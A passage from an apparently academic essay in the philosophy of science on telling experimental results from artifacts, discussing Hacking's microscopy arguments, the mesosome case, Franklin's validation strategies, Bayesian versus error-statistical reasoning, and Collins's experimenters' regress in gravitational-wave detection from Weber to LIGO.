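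Sending electrons through a slice and making a stain glow are physically unrelated processes. Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same pattern with nothing in the cell to cause it. The argument does not depend on any theory of what dense bodies are, and Skaer did not have one. Hacking infers only that the dots belong to the platelet, so his argument also differs from the common one that a theory must be true because it predicts so well.

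The strength of the argument depends on how artifacts arise, as some invented numbers can show. Suppose that a real structure shows up in each microscope with probability 0.9, and that each microscope has a probability of 0.05 of showing such a structure when there is none. If the two microscopes go wrong independently, the probability that both show the structure is

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it is real, and
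0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if it is an artifact.

Agreement is then 324 times as likely if the structure is real as if it is an artifact. Someone who at first thought it was an artifact, as Skaer did, say at odds of 10 to 1, should now think it is real at odds of about 32 to 1.

Now suppose instead that the error comes from preparing the specimen. The preparation has a probability of 0.05 of creating a false structure, and when it does, both microscopes show it. The probability of agreement is still 0.81 if the structure is real, but it is now 0.05 if the structure is an artifact, so agreement favors a real structure over an artifact by only about 16 to 1. A single microscope showing the structure would have favored a real one by 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1. The second microscope adds no support because it shows the same false structure as the first.

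An experimenter rarely knows which of these cases she is in. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that any artifact would come from the preparation, the ratio is

0.81 / (0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 112.

A fairly small suspicion of a shared fault therefore removes about two-thirds of the force of the agreement.

This doubt applies to Hacking's own example. In *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, Nederbragt (2003) points out that the dense bodies could still have been artifacts of how people collected, stored and prepared the blood. Using two microscopes ruled out artifacts of electron transmission and of fluorescence, but both were used on the same slices. Hacking does not claim that agreement is conclusive. He says that microscopy has to be combined with biochemistry, and that seeing the dense bodies in two ways does not show what they are.

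### The labeled grid and van Fraassen's reply

Hacking also uses the metal grid in a separate argument against the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is right about observable things. He counts something as observable if a person in the right place could see it unaided. The moons of Jupiter are observable in this sense because someone could travel there and look, but blood platelets are too small to see unaided from anywhere. Van Fraassen can therefore agree with everything biologists say about what their microscopes show and still decline to believe in platelets.

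Part of this dispute is about the word "see". Pacherie (1995), in *Do we see with microscopes?*, distinguishes accounts of seeing that require an image to form in the same way as in the eye from accounts based only on the information the image carries. Hacking's account is of the second kind. He accepts that people see with an acoustic microscope, which uses sound, as long as the sound interacts directly with the specimen and the result is a good map of its structure. But he admits that calling this "seeing" does not prove that the objects exist.

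The grid is meant to provide a stronger argument. Its makers draw it large in pen and ink, with a letter in each square. They then shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result, producing a disc barely visible to the naked eye. Under almost any kind of microscope, the disc shows the original squares and letters. Hacking says he knows that the image is accurate because people made the grid to be that way. Denying this would mean supposing that the shrinking process had produced something other than a grid, and that a dozen unrelated kinds of microscope all made it look like one.

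Van Fraassen replied in 1985 that this begs the question. Hacking assumes that the makers succeeded in producing a tiny lettered grid, but he and van Fraassen disagree about whether there are letters too small to see. Hacking even says that the makers can check the process with a microscope. He does have a partial answer, because the early stages of the reduction are visible. Someone can compare the drawing with a copy half its size, then compare that copy with another half its size, and see that the letters survive each time. It would be strange if the process stopped working exactly where human eyesight fails. This is a good reason to believe in the small letters, but it is an inference from visible things to invisible ones, and van Fraassen holds that science does not require anyone to make it. In later work he compared microscope images to rainbows, which many people can see and photograph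 although there is no colored arch in the sky.

Van Fraassen's reply to the argument from coincidence is more troubling for a working scientist. Microscopists keep the features that persist from one instrument to another, discard or correct the rest, and build new instruments to bring out the persistent features. After this selection, he says, it is no surprise that the images agree. Hacking himself later made a related point, arguing that laboratory sciences become stable because scientists adjust theories, apparatus and data to fit one another.

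Selection explains some agreement between instruments, but probably not the agreement Skaer found. Manufacturers had adjusted both kinds of microscope long before he took his pictures, and nobody could have adjusted them to match the arrangement of dots in one square of his grid. The objection is stronger when the same people choose which images to count after seeing them.

### Which instruments count as different

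The argument from coincidence requires instruments that work differently, and nobody can tell whether they do just by looking at them. Two light microscopes may look alike although one relies on fluorescence and the other on interference. Hacking calls such processes "essentially unrelated", but he knows this from physics. So judging that two instruments are independent seems to depend on theory after all.

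Post's example shows that the difficulty is more serious than Hacking allows. Physicists still trusted the molecular pictures after deciding that diffraction, not absorption, had produced them. But the change of theory affected which other pictures could support them. Anyone who had compared the molecular pictures with ones from another diffraction instrument would have had to reconsider how much support the agreement provided.

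The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* distinguishes two ways in which methods can be independent. They may use different physical processes, or scientists may need different theoretical assumptions to interpret their results. Usually both are true. In either case, the theory concerns the instruments and not the thing under study. A biologist who relies on physics to tell an electron beam from a fluorescent stain assumes nothing about platelets. The objection therefore shows that comparing instruments requires some theory, but not that the comparison must depend on the theory being tested.

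Experimenters can also look for shared causes directly. If they change one step of the preparation and a structure disappears from the images of both microscopes, they learn with little theory that the microscopes were not independent in that respect. This method only works for steps that somebody thinks of changing.

Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of science, doubts that agreement between methods provides much support for a result in practice. He argues that methods often disagree, and that when they agree, it is hard to judge whether they are really independent. The philosopher Sylvia Culp gives a good counterexample from DNA sequencing, where techniques that use different chemical processes and assumptions regularly give the same sequence. Nederbragt retells a case from her account in which two researchers, Sutcliffe and Gilbert, had sequenced a bacterial gene and compared their result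 with the sequence of the protein it codes for, which their colleague Knowles knew. They first used the protein sequence to check the DNA sequence, which is a form of calibration, and then used the DNA sequence to correct a few errors in the protein sequence.

### A structure that many preparations showed

For about twenty years many microbiologists believed in a part of the bacterial cell that turned out to be an artifact. Bacteria are too small for an ordinary light microscope to show much of what is inside them, so the evidence came from electron microscopes. These work in a vacuum, and the cells need a lot of preparation. Microscopists usually "fixed" them first, treating them with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide to preserve their structure. They then embedded them in resin and cut them into extremely thin slices.

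In 1953 Chapman and Hillier saw dense "peripheral bodies" in slices of one bacterial species, close to where a new wall was forming across the cell. Methods of fixing and slicing cells improved in the late 1950s, and in 1960 Fitz-James described a body made of membranes in the middle of the cell in another species and named it the mesosome. The following year Woutera van Iterson, who directed the electron microscopy laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that such bodies were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in larger cells. Other biologists thought that mesosomes attached the DNA to the cell membrane and helped to separate its two copies when the cell divided.

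In the 1960s microscopists began using freeze-fracturing, which did not need chemical fixation. They freeze the cells, break them open in a vacuum, coat the broken surface with metal, and look at the metal copy. At first the technique seemed to support the existence of mesosomes. *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (Nanninga, 1968) described how the outer membrane of mesosomes looked in cells prepared by a version of this method. Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, then compared cells fixed before freezing with unfixed cells in *The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation* (1971). He found many mesosomes in the fixed cells but only a few in young, unfixed ones. He proposed that either mesosomes exist in living cells but fall apart unless fixed, or fixation produces them.

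In *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, Nanninga (2023) recalls that his colleagues met this with disbelief at conferences and sometimes with open hostility. He ended his 1971 paper with a mild warning about chemically fixed material, and now says his real opinion was stronger.

In *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974), Higgins and Daneo-Moore tested this in a different bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*. They froze and broke cells after various treatments and counted how many contained mesosomes.

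| Treatment before freezing | Broken cells with mesosomes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Glycerol, cells kept warm | 27% |
| Chilling | 6% |
| Chilling, then glycerol | 50% |
| Fixing with glutaraldehyde | 72% |
| Fixing with osmium tetroxide | 65% |

On average they saw mesosomes about 92 percent less often in unfixed cells than in fixed ones. They nevertheless concluded that mesosomes were real. They suggested that a mesosome in an unfixed cell usually breaks straight across, which makes it hard to notice, while fixation or glycerol makes it break along its surface, where it is easy to see. This would explain the table, but so would the hypothesis that fixatives and glycerol create mesosomes or make them much more common.

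The researchers tested one way fixation might create these membrane structures. If a fixative stopped some of the cell's chemistry sooner than the rest, the membrane might keep growing abnormally for a while. The fixatives stopped the production of DNA, RNA and protein, and the uptake of glycerol into membrane material, so this explanation was unlikely. But the experiment could not rule out that the fixative directly damaged existing membranes. At some concentrations, the treated cells even lost glycerol they had already built into their membrane material.

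The figure for osmium tetroxide is an example of the selection that van Fraassen described. Higgins and Daneo-Moore noted that 65 percent agreed well with the 68 percent they found in thin slices of cells fixed in the same way, and they concluded that the two techniques gave the same answer. But the 65 percent came from their best fractures. They had left out fractures in which the inside of the cell looked smeared, partly because they rarely saw mesosomes in those. In most of their experiments with osmium tetroxide, the figure was between 8 and 14 percent. They reported all this openly, and smeared fractures may well be bad ones. But a comparison can't count for much as independent agreement if people choose the images partly by whether the structure appears in them.

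They also argued from intervention. When they stopped cells from making DNA before fixing them, the mesosomes were smaller. When they stopped cells from making protein, the average area of the mesosomes nearly doubled. They reasoned that mesosomes must be real if an experimenter can change their size by changing what the cell is doing. This argument resembles Hacking's, but its conclusion was false. An artifact can also depend on the state of the cell, since a fixative may damage some membranes more than others. Microscopists still see this effect. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* treats mesosomes as artifacts of fixation, but reports structures like them much more often in bacteria that a toxin had damaged than in healthy ones. Both groups were prepared in the same way, so the structures were evidence of something in the living cell, although not of a mesosome.

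Microinjection is better evidence because the experimenter acts on the object itself while she watches it. Higgins and Daneo-Moore acted on the whole cell and then used fixatives before they looked. Their case suggests that an intervention supports belief in a structure only if no step between the intervention and the image could have produced the structure.

By the early 1980s microscopists could also slice frozen cells and examine them without fixing, staining or drying them. Jacques Dubochet and colleagues did this in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983). Cutting damaged the cells badly, but the researchers could recognize the damage because it always followed the direction of the knife. They concluded that mesosomes are artifacts that appear in large numbers during fixation with osmium tetroxide. The excuse that Higgins and Daneo-Moore had offered did not apply to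 this method, because what a slice shows does not depend on where a membrane breaks. By the mid-1980s most microbiologists agreed that mesosomes are artifacts.

### What decided the matter

Philosophers call a result robust if independent methods agree on it. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness fails as a criterion in the case of the mesosome. Microscopists had seen mesosomes in specimens prepared in a variety of ways for about fifteen years, so by that criterion they should have kept believing in them. According to Nederbragt's summary of Rasmussen's account, microscopists appealed to several principles, including agreement with earlier results, agreement between methods, and even aesthetic quality. How they applied these principles kept changing, and the outcome depended on small differences in technique and on negotiation within research groups. Rasmussen also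 thought it important that biochemists never found any chemical activity belonging to the mesosome.

Culp, in *Defending Robustness* (1994), answered that he had not read enough of the research. She argued that microscopists did use robustness, and that the evidence against the mesosome was eventually more robust than the evidence for it. The preparations that showed many mesosomes nearly all involved chemical fixation, so they shared many assumptions. Freeze-fracturing without fixation did not rely on those assumptions, and biochemistry relied on even fewer. But nobody has a way to measure robustness, which weakens her account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the evidence conflicted for years, and that without such a measure the criterion cannot settle which conflicting evidence to accept.

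Robert Hudson rejected robustness altogether in *Mesosomes* (1999). If microscopists had demanded it, he argued, they would never have believed in mesosomes. He thinks they used "reliable process reasoning", trusting an image as far as they had reason to trust the process that made it. They first judged fixation to be reliable, but changed their minds when later experiments showed that fixatives damage membranes. The philosopher Marcel Weber agrees, and adds that this was just an ordinary demonstration that fixation causes mesosomes.

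Culp and Hudson disagree less than they appear to, as a calculation with the invented numbers from the platelet example can show. Suppose that thin slices of fixed cells show mesosomes and that frozen, unfixed cells do not. With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, this combination has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if mesosomes are real and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if they are artifacts. The conflict alone is therefore very weak evidence that mesosomes are real, favoring that view by less than 2 to 1.

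Higgins and Daneo-Moore in effect argued that freezing would miss most real mesosomes. If freezing shows them with a probability of only 0.1, the probability of the same results given real mesosomes rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the results favor mesosomes being real by 17 to 1. If instead freezing works well and fixatives produce such structures with a probability of 0.9, the probability of the results given artifacts is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and they count against mesosomes by more than 9 to 1. Culp is right that a method without fixation was crucial. Hudson is also right that nobody could interpret its disagreement with the older methods without knowing how reliable each method was.

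Nederbragt objects that the experiments Hudson cites came after people had begun to doubt the mesosome, and that researchers would have had little reason to examine their fixatives so closely if freeze-fracturing had not given a different result. This seems to explain why the inquiry started, but it doesn't show that the different result was enough to finish it, since Higgins and Daneo-Moore knew about that result and kept their belief.

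Nederbragt thinks that evidence from outside electron microscopy may have been decisive. The example of the nucleoid, the region of a bacterium that contains its DNA, supports this view. Dubochet's group found, in the same study in which it rejected mesosomes, that the nucleoid is also clear in fixed cells and indistinct in unfixed growing cells. Yet no one concluded that the nucleoid was an artifact. Biologists knew from genetics and biochemistry that bacteria have DNA, which must be somewhere in the cell, so they concluded only that fixation changes how the nucleoid looks. They had no such evidence for the mesosome, so when they stopped trusting the fixatives, they had little other reason to believe in it.

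## Checking an apparatus against known effects

Microscopists could compare fixed cells with frozen ones, but many other experimenters have only one kind of instrument for what they want to study, and some, such as radio astronomers observing a distant galaxy, cannot manipulate the object at all. Franklin (1993), in *Experimental Questions*, therefore accepts Hacking's arguments from intervention and from agreement between instruments but calls them incomplete. He adds seven strategies that physicists use to argue that a result is not an artifact. Physicists don't treat these strategies as rules but use as many as they conveniently can, and a result that has passed several can still be wrong.

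### Seven strategies and the theory each one uses

The most familiar strategy is calibration, in which experimenters test an apparatus on an input whose correct output they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light by wavelength. Physicists can point it at glowing hydrogen and see whether it shows the Balmer series, whose main visible lines lie at 656.3, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.2 nanometers. They don't need a theory of hydrogen to do this. Others had measured these wavelengths before Johann Balmer found a formula for them in 1885, and Niels Bohr explained the formula only 28 years later. Physicists must still assume the spectrometer responds to light from a new substance as it does to light from hydrogen.

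Experimenters can also check an apparatus by looking for an artifact they expect. Chemists who measured the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to mix the sample into an oil paste. The oil's spectrum should then appear superimposed on the sample's. To use this check, the chemists needed only an earlier measurement of the oil by itself.

Franklin calls the elimination of other explanations the Sherlock Holmes strategy. When the two Voyager spacecraft passed Saturn, scientists picked up radio signals that they attributed to electric discharges in the planet's rings. They argued that faulty transmission, Saturn's surroundings, lightning and dust could not have produced the signals. They needed some theory of each alternative, such as what signal lightning would produce, but no theory of the rings. The strategy fails if scientists wrongly eliminate the true explanation, as they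 did here. Researchers later used data from the Cassini spacecraft to link the signals to thunderstorms in Saturn's atmosphere.

Sometimes the results themselves are hard to explain as an artifact. A poor telescope might well have shown Galileo false spots of light near Jupiter, but it would hardly have made them disappear and return like eclipsed moons, or obey Kepler's third law, by which the cube of a moon's distance is proportional to the square of its period. Callisto is 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io and takes 9.43 times as long to go around, and 4.46³ and 9.43² are both about 89. This argument relies on a law about the moons themselves, so if that law were the only reason to trust the data, nobody could use the same data to test whether the moons obey it.

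The danger of circularity is greatest when physicists support a result with a full theory of the phenomenon. In 1983 two groups at CERN reported the W boson, a particle that the unified theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces required. They measured its mass as 81 and 80 GeV, with errors of 5 GeV or more, and the theory predicted 82. Franklin thinks this agreement helped to validate the results, because a background process would be very unlikely to imitate the particle at the predicted mass. That seems right as long as physicists had other good evidence for the theory. But the more they relied on the agreement, the less independent the measurement was of the theory.

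Agreement with theory can also make experimenters stop looking for mistakes. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their model implied. Others repeated the measurement many times and settled on a value close to 2.

Physicists also trust an apparatus because they have good evidence for the theory of how it works, as with the electron microscope and the radio telescope. This theory may be high-level, such as quantum mechanics, but it is usually not the one they use the instrument to test.

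The last strategy is statistical, and it relies on probability theory and on a model of what the experimenters would see if there were no effect. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles by sorting events into narrow ranges of mass, called bins, and looking for a bump above a smooth background. They usually accepted a bump of three standard deviations. Chance alone produces a deviation that large in a given bin with a probability of only 0.27%. But a physicist who looks at 100 independent bins has a probability of

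1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24

of finding at least one. (The 0.27% includes dips as well as bumps. For bumps alone the answer is about 13%.) Since physicists were plotting a large number of graphs every year, some of them were almost bound to find particles that did not exist.

They therefore raised the threshold to four standard deviations. The probability that chance alone produces a deviation at least that large is 0.0064% per bin and about 0.6% in 100 bins. This is still not strict enough for a whole field. If physicists examine 10,000 bins in a year, they should expect 27 false signals at three standard deviations and have almost an even chance of at least one at four. Particle physicists now usually require five standard deviations before they claim a discovery.

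### Two accounts of why a check justifies belief

Franklin's list describes what physicists do, and he has tried to explain why it should convince anyone. In *Experimental results* (1990), a chapter of his book *Experiment, Right or Wrong*, he adopts a Bayesian approach, which holds that people's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability and that people should update them by Bayes's theorem when they get new evidence. Franklin takes these degrees of belief to be subjective, reflecting each scientist's judgment. He and the philosopher Colin Howson had already applied this approach to experiments in *It Probably is a Valid Experimental Result* (1988).

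The new spectrometer can illustrate it, with invented numbers. Let G be the hypothesis that the spectrometer works properly, and suppose that a physicist gives G a probability of 0.5 before the check. A working spectrometer shows the hydrogen lines in the right places with probability 0.95, and a faulty one does so by luck with probability 0.05. If it passes, then

P(G | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95.

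She then uses the spectrometer on a new substance and sees a line. Suppose that such a line is real with probability 0.9 if the spectrometer works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Without the check, her probability that the line is real should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. With the check, it should be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. Seeing the hydrogen lines supports her result, even though the new substance contains no hydrogen, because it makes it more likely that the spectrometer works.

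Mayo (1996), in *The New Experimentalism and the Bayesian Way*, thinks this is the wrong kind of justification. Her own error-statistical account develops the rule she drew from the neutral-current case. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. Suppose the hypothesis is that the spectrometer misreads wavelengths by no more than a nanometer. A spectrometer with a larger error would fail the hydrogen check 95% of the time. This one passed, so there is good evidence that its error is not that large. The 95% is how often the check catches such an error, and nobody has to assign a probability to the hypothesis itself.

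On Mayo's account, the physicist has to ask which faults each check could detect. All four hydrogen lines are in the visible range, so a spectrometer that goes wrong only in the ultraviolet will pass as easily as a perfect one, and passing is no evidence either way about that fault. A Bayesian can reach the same conclusion by giving each kind of fault its own probability, since evidence that is equally likely with and without a fault doesn't change the odds of that fault. So the two accounts agree about which checks are informative in this example.

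Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about prior probabilities. A colleague who gives the spectrometer a 10% chance of working should, by the same formula, end up at 68%. Mayo objects that science needs a way to say what the evidence shows apart from the opinions people started with. She draws on Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote that the probability of a hypothesis would make sense only "if universes were as plenty as blackberries", so that someone could count the ones where it is true. She also complains that Bayesians leave out the most important part of experimental work. Howson and Peter Urbach wrote that their theory does not address whether scientists are right to accept their data.

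This last complaint is less damaging to Franklin and Howson's use of the theory. They treat the validity of a result as the hypothesis, so the data they have to accept are more basic, such as the positions of the lines on the plate. Someone still has to accept those data, but physicists seldom disagree about them.

We have only one universe, but we can have many spectrometers. Suppose that a workshop has built 1,000 of this design and that only 100 work. About 95 of the working ones will pass the check, and so will about 45 of the 900 faulty ones. Of the 140 that pass, 68% work. The colleague's 10% is now a frequency, and Mayo accepts Bayes's theorem for such cases. A buyer who knew only that the check catches 95% of faulty instruments would not know that about a third of those that pass are faulty. Howson has argued that methods like Mayo's are in error. In her reply, Mayo (1997) grants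 that they can seem to license counterintuitive inferences if only a low rate of error in the long run matters, but she says her version requires more.

When experimenters build the first instrument of its kind, they have no such record. Their prior probabilities then depend on opinion, which may include opinion of the theory under test. Mayo's account is more attractive here, as long as they know what the instrument would do if it were faulty.

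### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that experimenters can know whether their apparatus works when nobody has detected the phenomenon before. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. He did eight interviews in Britain and America that year and another 14 in 1975 and 1976, as he recalls in *The book, the author, the community and expertise* (2016). In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, he drew on these interviews for an argument he named the experimenters' regress.

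Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that violent events in space send out gravitational waves, tiny ripples that stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Whether a detector should register any depends on whether strong enough waves are reaching the earth. To find that out, physicists have to build a good detector and look. But Collins, in a passage quoted in Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, says that "we won't know if we have built a good detector" until it gives the correct outcome. Nobody knows what that outcome is until somebody has built a good detector.

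In most laboratory work the circle causes no problems, because people already agree on what should happen. A physicist who copies a colleague's laser can see whether it works. Collins thinks nobody can write down experimental skill completely, so people usually judge whether an experimenter has it by whether she gets the right result. When scientists disagree about the right result, they also disagree about who did the experiment competently.

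If Collins is right, calibration does not solve the problem. Calibration requires a surrogate signal, which is a known, artificial input that stands in for the unknown one. To infer that the detector would have registered the real signal, physicists have to assume that the surrogate resembles it in every way that matters. They usually find this assumption too obvious to mention, but someone can deny it in a controversy.

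### Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves

Collins's main case began with Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland. Weber hung aluminum bars weighing about a ton and a half from wires in vacuum chambers. A gravitational wave should make such a bar vibrate very faintly, and crystals attached to the bar would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Heat also makes the bar vibrate, so Weber used one bar in Maryland and another at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago and looked for peaks that occurred in both at once. To estimate how many of these coincided by chance, he shifted one record by some seconds and counted again. If the unshifted records had more coincidences than the shifted ones, the excess needed a common cause. In 1969 he claimed to have detected gravitational waves, at about seven peaks a day.

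This was hard to believe, because the rate was about 1,000 times what physicists had calculated from general relativity. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, says that Weber's results were still credible enough for several groups to try to reproduce them. Six experiments found nothing. Feiten, drawing on Collins's account, reports that Weber criticized all six and that his critics found fault with five. Weber said, for example, that one bar built by Richard Garwin and a colleague at IBM had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector.

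Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, and they could find the pulses in their data with a "linear" method of analysis. This method responded to sudden changes in either the size or the timing of a bar's vibration. Weber preferred a "nonlinear" method that responded to the vibration's energy, and neither he nor his critics could detect the calibration pulses with it. He admitted that the linear method was better for short pulses, which most physicists expected gravitational waves to produce. But the nonlinear method found more coincidences in his own data, so he concluded that gravitational waves must come in longer pulses.

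Collins sees this as an example of the regress, because Weber used his result to decide what gravitational waves are like and then used that decision to defend his apparatus. But the critics had a good answer. The groups exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. The critics also applied Weber's nonlinear method to their own data and looked specifically for long pulses, and still found nothing. If the waves were the kind Weber's method was good at finding, others who used it should have found them too.

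Weber's critics also found mistakes in his evidence. In *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, an exchange of letters in Physics Today in December 1974, Garwin described a programming error that David Douglass of the University of Rochester discovered. Weber's computer divided the data into records of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If one bar had a peak in the first or last interval of a record, the program wrongly counted it as coinciding with the other bar's next peak, whenever that came. On a tape covering four days, this error created nearly all the "real" coincidences.

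Weber made an even more embarrassing mistake about clocks. He had reported an excess of 2.6 standard deviations in coincidences between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. The excess appeared at a delay of 1.2 seconds, which seemed to match a known difference between the clocks. But one laboratory had recorded its data in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so Weber had compared data taken four hours apart. Garwin pointed out that, to produce this excess, gravitational waves would have had to take four hours and 1.2 seconds to travel between the bars.

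Garwin suspected that Weber's group had also chosen its data too freely. His colleague James Levine used two streams of random numbers to show the effect of such selection. He divided them into 40 segments and tried three thresholds for what counted as a peak in each stream. That gave nine combinations per segment, and he kept whichever produced the most coincidences at zero delay. Chance alone should have produced a total of 1,811 coincidences, with a standard deviation of 42. Levine got 258 more, an excess of about six standard deviations. The average gain in a single segment was only about one standard deviation, too small to notice, but over 40 segments the gains add up while the random fluctuations mostly cancel.

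Levine's demonstration repeats the problem of the 100 bins, and it fits Mayo's account well. Anyone who selects thresholds this way will find a large excess whether or not there are waves, so finding one is not a severe test. A Bayesian will agree if the description of the evidence includes how Levine chose the thresholds, but someone who heard only about the six standard deviations would be badly misled.

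Weber made some fair points in his reply. He said his group had corrected the programming error, that two other laboratories had made larger errors on the same tape, and that the corrected tape still gave eight events a day. He had never claimed in print a positive result from the Rochester comparison. He also denied adjusting his thresholds to maximize the result, and in 1976 he published data showing an excess at many thresholds. By then almost all physicists had concluded that he was wrong, and hardly anyone responded.

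### Whether the physicists escaped the regress

Franklin considers this a reasoned judgment. The critics had more results, had cross-checked them and had calibrated their detectors, while Weber had made several serious errors. Physicists had no formal rule for how many errors were too many, but Franklin thinks they didn't need one.

Collins thinks these arguments alone could not have settled the matter. The physicists he interviewed gave him many other reasons for trusting or distrusting an experiment, including the experimenter's personality, university, nationality and history of failures. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), he argues that the negative results were ambiguous, since a physicist who found nothing might simply have lacked skill. Garwin was the first to state in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, and this seemed to encourage others to do the same. A member of one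 rival group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting that the group had found nothing would have gone unnoticed.

As Feiten notes, physicists may have used such reasons and still had scientific ones. In a note on *Changing Order* (1985), Collins says he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He claims that calibration works by restricting how people may interpret the results. Weber weakened his case when he agreed to calibrate with electrostatic pulses, and Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused. One physicist objected that a pulse applied to the end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on all of it.

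The dispute involved two conclusions, and the regress is a problem for only one of them. It is not a problem for the critics' conclusion that Weber had no good evidence for gravitational waves, because they could show this without knowing whether the waves exist or what they are like. Nobody on either side thought that a wave could take four hours to get from Maryland to Rochester, so an excess at that delay had to come from something else. Similarly, to test Pettersson's assistants, Chadwick needed to know only when the path to the screen was blocked.

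Garwin also argued from the theory of the apparatus alone that gravitational waves could not have produced Weber's excess. The filter in Weber's electronics would spread the effect of any sudden disturbance of the bar over several tenths of a second, but the excess lay entirely within a single tenth.

The critics also concluded that waves as strong as Weber claimed were not reaching the earth. This required knowing that their own detectors would have registered such waves, and Collins is right that they relied on a surrogate to establish this. Weber had even suggested how the surrogate might mislead them. A gravitational wave might release energy stored in the metal, making a bar much more sensitive than anyone had calculated. To test this, Ronald Drever and his colleagues spent two months injecting pulses that were too weak to detect unless the bar amplified them, and it amplified none.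 Weber could still have answered that only gravitational waves release the energy.

Some physicists tried to make the surrogate signal more like a gravitational wave by moving or spinning masses near a bar, so that their gravity pulled on all of it. Collins replies that Weber could have rejected these tests too, because the changing pull of a nearby mass is not a wave. Nobody can produce gravitational waves strong enough to detect, so this objection can be raised against any surrogate. But a difference between two signals undermines a calibration only if it affects the detector. Until someone can explain how it would, the calibration might be wrong, but the objection gives little reason to think that it is.

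In less controversial work, physicists can often test the resemblance. Perovic (2017) discusses the dispute between Franklin and Collins in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*. To measure the photons from a Higgs boson, physicists at the collider need to know how a detector responds to high-energy photons. They set the energy scale mostly with electrons from decaying Z bosons, whose mass they know very precisely from earlier colliders. Electrons and photons behave similarly, but not identically, in the part of the detector that measures their energy. So the physicists also check the scale with the smaller number of photons that some Z bosons emit as they decay. They therefore don't have to rely on the electrons alone to show that electrons are an accurate surrogate.

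### LIGO's injected signals

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) made the first detection of gravitational waves that physicists generally accept, in September 2015. It has two detectors about 3,000 kilometers apart, in Washington State and Louisiana. In each, laser light travels along two 4-kilometer arms and reflects off hanging mirrors. A gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, and physicists measure the difference.

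To inject a signal, they push on a mirror in the way that they expect a wave to move it. One method is to shine a second laser on the mirror. If the power of this laser varies by an amount P at frequency f, a mirror of mass M moves back and forth by about

x = 2P / (c M (2πf)²),

where c is the speed of light. The wave detected in 2015 changed the arms by roughly one part in 10²¹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ meters. To move a 40-kilogram mirror that far at 100 cycles per second, P has to be about 0.01 watts. The formula combines the pressure of light with Newton's second law. It does not depend on general relativity, so the physicists can check how well they measure a mirror's motion without assuming the theory that predicts gravitational waves.

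LIGO has also tested its own members this way. In a "blind injection", a few people secretly add a false signal, and the rest of the collaboration has to decide whether it is real. In September 2010 the detectors registered what looked like two dense stars spiraling into each other. The physicists analyzed the signal for months and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was an injection. This tested much more than the critics' pulses had, because it showed that the whole procedure, including the arguments among hundreds of people about what to believe, could pick out a signal of that kind. When the 2015 signal arrived, the physicists had to confirm that nobody had injected it.

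But an injection moves the mirror directly, so it cannot show that a gravitational wave would move the mirror in that way. Physicists infer this from general relativity, and Collins's objection still applies to that inference. The objection applies much less to the other steps, because injections show that LIGO would detect such a motion and that its analysis would not usually discard it.

The 2015 detection depended less on general relativity than this may suggest. LIGO searches its data for the wave shapes that the theory predicts, and separately for any brief disturbance that appears in both detectors within about ten milliseconds, the longest a wave moving at the speed of light could take between them. The second kind of search found the signal first. Researchers then found that the signal's shape matched the prediction for two merging black holes, an example of Franklin's strategy of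 supporting a result with a theory of the phenomenon.

In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016), Collins asks why people believe this detection when they rejected the earlier ones. He thinks a sociologist should explain the difference without saying that the waves were real this time. He also observes that physicists can now judge a detector by whether it finds gravitational waves, much as they judge a laser. His account describes this change well but doesn't explain why physicists were justified in making it.

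Part of the justification came in August 2017, when LIGO and the European detector Virgo recorded a signal from two merging neutron stars. About 1.7 seconds after the signal ended, satellites detected a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky, and within a day astronomers had found a new source of light in a galaxy there. Astronomers had not selected the gamma rays for their resemblance to a gravitational wave, and the satellites did not rely on hanging mirrors, as LIGO and Virgo do. Connecting the burst with the merger required some theory, but astronomers now had evidence of the merger from instruments other than gravitational-wave detectors. Almost all of LIGO's other signals come from black holes, and nobody has confirmed any light accompanying those.

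## Theory, experiment and instruments changing at different times

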